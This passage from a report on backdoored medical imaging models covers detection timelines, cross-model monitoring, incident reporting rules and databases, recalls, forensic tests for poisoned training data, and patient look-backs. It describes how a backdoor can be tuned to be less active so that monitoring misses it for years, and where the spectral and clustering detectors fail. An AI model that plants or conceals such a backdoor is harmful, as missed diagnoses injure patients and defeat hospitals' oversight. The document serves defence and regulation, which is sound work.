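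At that rate, the system would warn about roughly 92 of the 114 bleeds that the stronger backdoor makes the example network's model miss each year. It would also give about two unneeded warnings a day across the network. If the network counted warnings by group, the affected group's total would rise from about 58 a year to 150, an increase the network could detect in about three weeks. The weaker backdoor would add only about 15 warnings a year, and the network would need more than a year and a half to detect the increase.

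Nobody has tested the system against a backdoor, and these figures assume that the monitoring models don't have the same backdoor as the product. Fang and colleagues trained their monitoring models on a public collection of head CTs and don't know whether the product's maker used the same collection.

#### MEDLEY

Abtahi and colleagues' proposed comparison of old and new model versions is part of MEDLEY, a broader system that some of the same researchers described in an earlier paper. MEDLEY would also compare models from different vendors. The hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes. Warning signs would include a sudden rise in disagreement about one patient group and disagreements that cluster in time or around one type of decision. If several vendors' current models agreed with one another but differed from older versions, the more likely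 explanation would be a change in medical practice or equipment.

Abtahi and colleagues say MEDLEY is unvalidated, and they do not know how many alerts it would produce or how much computing it would need. Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Flanders and colleagues considered using several image-reading models to check a commercial product and called the cost prohibitive. A hospital could save money by running the extra models on only a sample of scans, but it would take longer to find a failure in a small patient group.

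### Is six to twelve months realistic?

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to discover that a pneumonia model fails for particular groups. They estimate more than a year for a backdoor planted by a vendor or through training shared between hospitals. They say they based these estimates on expert judgement, informed by attack experiments.

Their estimate is too pessimistic for a hospital that checks results by group if the backdoor is often active. The example network should find the stronger backdoor within a couple of months, even with a third of the misses hidden and 20 groups to check. The estimate is about right for the weaker backdoor, which would take five to ten months to find with complete diagnoses and longer without them.

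It also seems reasonable for a hospital that doesn't monitor accuracy at all. Abtahi and colleagues expect discovery to come from a study of patient outcomes, a chance cluster of cases or an insider who speaks up. Suppose the example network learns of missed bleeds only when somebody happens to discover them, and that this happens for one in ten. With 35 extra misses a year in the affected group, it would need a little over 14 months to see a convincing excess, even if somebody sorted the cases by group. If it learned of half the misses, it would need about three months.

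An attacker could keep the backdoor hidden longer by making it less active, but it would then harm fewer patients each year. If it affected only 1% of the group's bleeds, the network would need more than eight years to detect it, even with complete diagnoses. The model would miss about four extra bleeds a year, or roughly 33 before detection. The backdoor that affects 30% would cause three extra misses before detection.

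## Reporting to manufacturers and regulators, and finding the cause

Suppose the example network's monitoring shows that its model misses a third of the bleeds in one group of patients. The network can stop using the software for those patients the same day, but other hospitals may be running the same model without knowing about the problem. They depend on the manufacturer and regulators to warn them, but the reporting rules mostly concern individual patients who were harmed. The network will also struggle to find the cause alone, because the manufacturer usually holds the training data.

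### Who must report, and by when

In the US, reports of faulty devices go to the FDA, which publishes them in the MAUDE database. The table lists the main duties in the US, the EU and Great Britain. Great Britain adopted the EU's deadlines in June 2025.

| Who reports | What they must report | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | A death or serious injury the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days |
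| US manufacturer | A reportable event that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US hospital | A death (to the FDA and the manufacturer) or a serious injury (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |
| EU or British manufacturer | A serious incident | 15 days |
| EU or British manufacturer | A death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health | 10 days |
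| EU or British manufacturer | A serious threat to public health | 2 days |

A US hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that hasn't hurt anybody. The example network could therefore hold strong evidence of a faulty model without having to tell anyone. It would almost certainly complain to the manufacturer, though, and the manufacturer would then have 30 days to report the malfunction. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation.

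EU manufacturers must also report trends, meaning a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious on their own. This duty comes closest to matching the kind of evidence the network has, but it doesn't require a breakdown by patient group.

The EU's AI Act will add duties that would help an investigator. Makers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logs, document their training data and take measures against data poisoning. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, most incidents involving medical AI will be reported under the existing device rules. The Act itself will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, which might include a model's failure on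 patients from one ethnic group.

In the US, device reporting rules don't apply to certain software that advises clinicians on treatment, if the clinician can review the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

### Whether a missed bleed counts as a malfunction

Under US rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its specifications or to perform as intended. A model with a stated sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss one bleed in 20, so its manufacturer can reasonably treat a single miss as normal performance.

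*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the device was wrong. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is clearly faulty, but a system that collects reports one patient at a time would not show this.

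A missed bleed can be reportable if the patient was seriously harmed, because the US reporting duty covers any device that may have contributed to an injury, even one that worked as designed. Babic and colleagues describe such a report from 2019. A patient whose heart analysis came back negative later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the analysis had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, then concluded that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

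EU rules are somewhat broader. They cover incidents that might have led to serious harm, and EU guidance counts a delayed diagnosis as indirect harm.

The network's figures by patient group would make it hard for the manufacturer to call the misses normal. But the manufacturer may have promised only an overall sensitivity, which even the stronger backdoor barely lowers. Manufacturers seldom publish results by group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found a published clinical study for 13 of 43 recalled AI devices. One of those studies gave results by sex and two by age.

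### What reaches the database

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. Only two reports involved software that alerts radiologists to urgent findings, an FDA category that includes many products that detect brain bleeds. The Stockholm comparison showed that such products routinely miss bleeds, so almost none of those misses can have led to a report.

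The reports that do arrive often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 73% did not specify whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on AI devices and judged that AI may have played a part in 108 of them. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to judge.

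An earlier analysis of 266 reports, described in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, found that 82% involved problems with the data going into the AI. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. This may partly be because clinicians can see when a scan fails to load, whereas a wrong "normal" result looks the same as a correct one.

Reports on medical devices in general are often late. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* describes a study of about 4.4 million reports. Manufacturers filed 402,891 (9%) more than 180 days after they learned of the event, and another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Reports were late more often for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%), according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

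Some manufacturers also combine many events in one summary report. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the FDA said it ended such a programme in 2019 but continued to allow summaries through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summaries in a study he describes, manufacturers identified no problem with the device or its use. In another 11%, they wrongly reported a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

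Clinicians rarely report device-related adverse events. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) combined surveys of health workers. About 45% had come across one, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Answers varied widely between the surveys.

European records are also hard to use. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that searches had to be adapted to each national database, none of which had a code for AI. The reporting part of EUDAMED, the EU's central database, was not yet operating.

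A search of these databases would therefore provide little evidence about whether a backdoor has ever harmed a patient. A case could already be in MAUDE, recorded as an unexplained false negative.

### When reports rise sharply

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least ten of these described injuries, including two strokes after damage to a major artery.

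Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence linking the device or its AI to any injury. Both stroke patients have sued, and Acclarent denies their claims.

The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, which is a good reason to investigate. But MAUDE doesn't record how many operations used the device, so some of the rise may come from wider use. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. A direct test would compare the positions that the old and new software calculate from the same recorded data.

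A backdoored diagnostic model would probably produce a much weaker signal, because a missed bleed may never be discovered, whereas a surgeon may notice during the operation that an instrument is in the wrong place.

Manufacturers also have considerable influence over how the reports are interpreted. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one of these events and that no patient was harmed, but it declined to explain every case fully.

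The FDA has fewer specialists to challenge such conclusions than it did in early 2025. A unit that tested medical AI by trying to make it fail lost about 15 of its 40 scientists, current and former staff told Reuters. The US health department says the agency still applies rigorous standards and recruits AI experts.

### Recalls

A manufacturer that accepts its model is faulty can recall it. For software, this often means sending users a corrected version. US recalls are mostly voluntary, though the FDA can order one if a company refuses to act on a danger to health. In Europe, manufacturers must send users a field safety notice that explains the corrective action.

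*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors prompted 109 of them, so companies recall AI products for giving wrong answers. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended in November 2024.

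Recalls don't always depend on MAUDE reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall. For 22 of the 43, it found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in 18 European countries. Some manufacturers probably found the fault through their own checks, although searching by product name may have missed some reports.

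Companies had recalled 2.1% of the products that were software alone, against 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment. Lee and colleagues point out that their count leaves out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, so the lower rate may not mean that pure software is safer. A manufacturer that replaced a backdoored model in a routine update could remove the danger without other hospitals learning that they needed to recheck past patients.

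*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports the recorded causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 42%, and the company was still investigating another 23%. The categories do not include tampering, so a backdoor might well be recorded under "software design" or "other". The manufacturer normally determines the cause and the FDA checks its reasoning. This works less well if an employee of the manufacturer poisoned the data.

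### Existing controls or new reporting fields

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure how well AI devices perform in use. Industry groups replied that it should rely on its existing rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The trade association AdvaMed argued against a separate framework for AI. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association noted that all manufacturers must already monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with products that fail to meet requirements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said companies already collect device logs and complaints.

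This argument is reasonable for faults that are already known. Current rules would require a manufacturer that learned of a backdoor to investigate and correct it, so a second set of procedures would add little. But complaints are a poor way to discover a backdoor, because people can't complain about a missed bleed until someone notices that it was missed.

The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change the reporting form. It told the agency that the form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but no details on risks specific to AI. If the form also had the fields suggested earlier for hospitals' own incident forms, the FDA could combine cases from many hospitals, though each hospital would still have to notice its own cases.

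Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months on major changes to the training data or to the way hospitals use the device. They also recommend asking for performance results by demographic group. For a backdoor aimed at one group, those results would help more than better reports on individual patients, because the fault becomes clear only across many cases. Smaller manufacturers would face substantial costs, since someone has to supply correct diagnoses for every group.

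### Reconstructing the failure

The network's first task is to preserve evidence. Before anyone installs an update, the network should save the model version and settings, the model's output on each scan, and the original images. If the model runs on the manufacturer's servers, the network has to ask the manufacturer to keep a copy.

Investigators can then rerun the saved model on past scans with known diagnoses. If it now flags bleeds that it missed in practice, something probably went wrong before the scans reached the model, such as a faulty connection or an altered image. If it still misses them, the fault is more likely to be in the model. Investigators also need to check the stored images, because someone could have added a mark before the hospital archived them.

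Comparing the model with an earlier, clean version on the same scans is especially powerful, since differences between patients can't explain the result. The weaker backdoor, for example, affects 5% of the group's bleeds and would take five or six months to detect through monitoring. Among the group's 400 bleeds in a year, it would make the new version miss 19 that the old one caught. If ordinary differences between the versions also made each miss ten bleeds that the other caught, the new version would miss 29 that the old one caught, and the old version would miss 10 that the new one caught. Chance would produce an imbalance this large in only about one in 300 comparisons.

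Investigators can look for the trigger by changing one thing at a time. If covering a small mark in the corner of a scan makes the model flag a bleed it had missed, the mark is almost certainly the trigger. They cannot remove a patient's age or sex from a scan, but they could compare bleeds of similar size and position in patients inside and outside the suspected group, scanned on the same machines.

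The manufacturer can also have radiologists re-read some of the training scans. Suppose that 10% of the group's training scans show a bleed and an attacker has relabelled half of those as normal. About 5% of the group's "normal" scans would then contain a bleed, and a random sample of 100 of them would almost certainly include at least one mislabelled scan. This check works at any dataset size if the attacker relabelled a large share of the group's bleeds. In the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, attacks did clear damage only when they relabelled a large share. Wrong labels would not prove an attack, though, because undertesting can also produce them.

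### Two tests for poisoned training data

Security researchers have developed tests that look for poisoned samples without knowing the trigger. The tests examine the numbers that the model computes from each image. The model may give a poisoned scan the same label as a clean one for a different reason, and this difference can show up in the numbers.

The spectral signature test takes all the training samples with one label, subtracts their average and finds the direction in which the rest of the numbers vary most. Each sample's score is

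s = (a · v)²

where a is the sample's list of numbers after the subtraction and v is that direction. Poisoned samples tend to have high scores. Activation clustering instead splits the samples with each label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious if it is small enough.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging Models*, Tamang (2026) tried both tests on a public set of chest X-rays and on everyday photographs. He added a small white square to some training images and changed their labels, then trained five models at each level of poisoning. The table gives the AUC for the spectral test (0.5 is no better than guessing).

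| Images | Share poisoned | Attack success | Spectral test (AUC) | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.94 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.89 | 99.5% |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 0.93 | 91.6% |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 0.81 | 96.0% |
| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0.55 | 0% |

Clustering raised no false alarms on 4,708 unpoisoned X-rays in any of the five runs. It also raised none on clean photographs in three runs, but it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of them in the other two, and Tamang could not explain why.

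Both tests failed on the most heavily poisoned photographs, although the backdoor worked almost perfectly. The clustering test probably failed because it ignores any cluster with more than 35% of the samples, and poisoned images made up half of the targeted label. The spectral test doesn't use that rule, and its failure remains unexplained.

Combining the two scores worked better than the spectral test alone for X-rays, but Tamang did not show that it was better than clustering alone. In the one run he describes, selecting only the images that both tests flagged found 62% of the poisoned images, while clustering alone found all of them.

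The X-ray results are impressive but come from an easy case. The images measured 28 by 28 pixels, far too small for a radiologist to use, and every poisoned image carried the same bright square. Tamang did not test label poisoning, which leaves no mark on the image. If an attacker relabelled half of the affected group's bleeds as normal in the example network's data, those scans would make up about 0.4% of the scans labelled normal. The lowest share in Tamang's X-ray tests was nearly 4%.

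Both tests also require access to the model's internal numbers and the whole training set, which a hospital rarely has. A manufacturer that built its product on someone else's model may not have all the data either.

### Tracing and telling patients

The network can start a look-back, a systematic re-reading of past scans, before it knows the cause. Hospitals have long done this when they suspected a radiologist of making errors. The Irish health service's *Review of Chest X-Rays and CT Scans* (2008), for example, covers a temporary radiologist's work at hospitals in Louth and Meath and includes the letters sent to patients.

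A larger review at University Hospital Kerry followed three serious incidents and covered every scan that one temporary consultant had reported between March 2016 and July 2017, according to The Journal's *11 patients had their cancer diagnosis delayed and four have since died* (2018). The health service approved the review in late August 2017 and six outside radiologists took part, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. They had looked at all the images by 15 February 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Kerry hospital review reveals 10 missed or delayed diagnoses*. The table combines the final figures from The Journal (2018) and The Irish Times' *Kerry scans review finds 11 cancer patients had a delayed diagnosis*.

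| Result of the Kerry review | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans re-read | 46,234 |
| Patients whose scans were re-read | about 26,750 |
| Patients recalled | 422 |
| Patients who needed follow-up at the hospital after repeat scans | 59 |
| Patients sent to other hospitals for specialist care | 10 |
| Patients seriously affected by a delayed cancer diagnosis | 11 |
| Deaths among those 11 by the time of the report | 4 |

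Six of the 11 had lung cancer. The review also found three previously unidentified cancers. About 97% of the scans received the best score, and roughly 3% had some kind of problem. That is no higher than radiologists' usual error rate, so an overall count would not have singled out this radiologist.

The hospital wrote to all the patients with the outcome of their review and made a full disclosure to those seriously affected and their families, according to RTÉ. The early figures had been much more reassuring than the final ones. When the radiologists had re-read about 18,000 scans, the hospital had recalled only 21 patients and reported no major missed cases. A hospital that announces a look-back should therefore not promise patients early on that few of them are affected.

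A look-back for a faulty model can be narrower. Suppose the example network had used the model with the stronger backdoor for two years. The model would have called about 7,000 of the affected group's scans normal. Re-reading them at 8 to 14 minutes each would take about 930 to 1,630 hours, compared with more than 13,000 hours for all 100,000 scans. By the earlier high estimate, the 7,000 would include about 70 bleeds that radiologists had missed because of the backdoor. The network could run another company's model on these scans and re-read the flagged ones first. The network should also re-read a sample of other patients' scans, in case the trigger affects them too.

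The order of re-reading matters because some patients can still benefit. Re-reading a scan may find a lung tumour in time to treat it, but most of the harm from a bleed two years ago has already happened. Even so, a patient who takes blood thinners needs to know about an old bleed, and a bereaved family may want an explanation.

The network should immediately call patients whose diagnosis has changed and offer them an appointment. Letters to everyone else can say that the software may have missed findings, that a radiologist has rechecked their scan, and whom to call with questions. If the affected group is an ethnic minority, the letters should also explain why the hospital is contacting its members, or some may conclude that it is unsafe for them to return.
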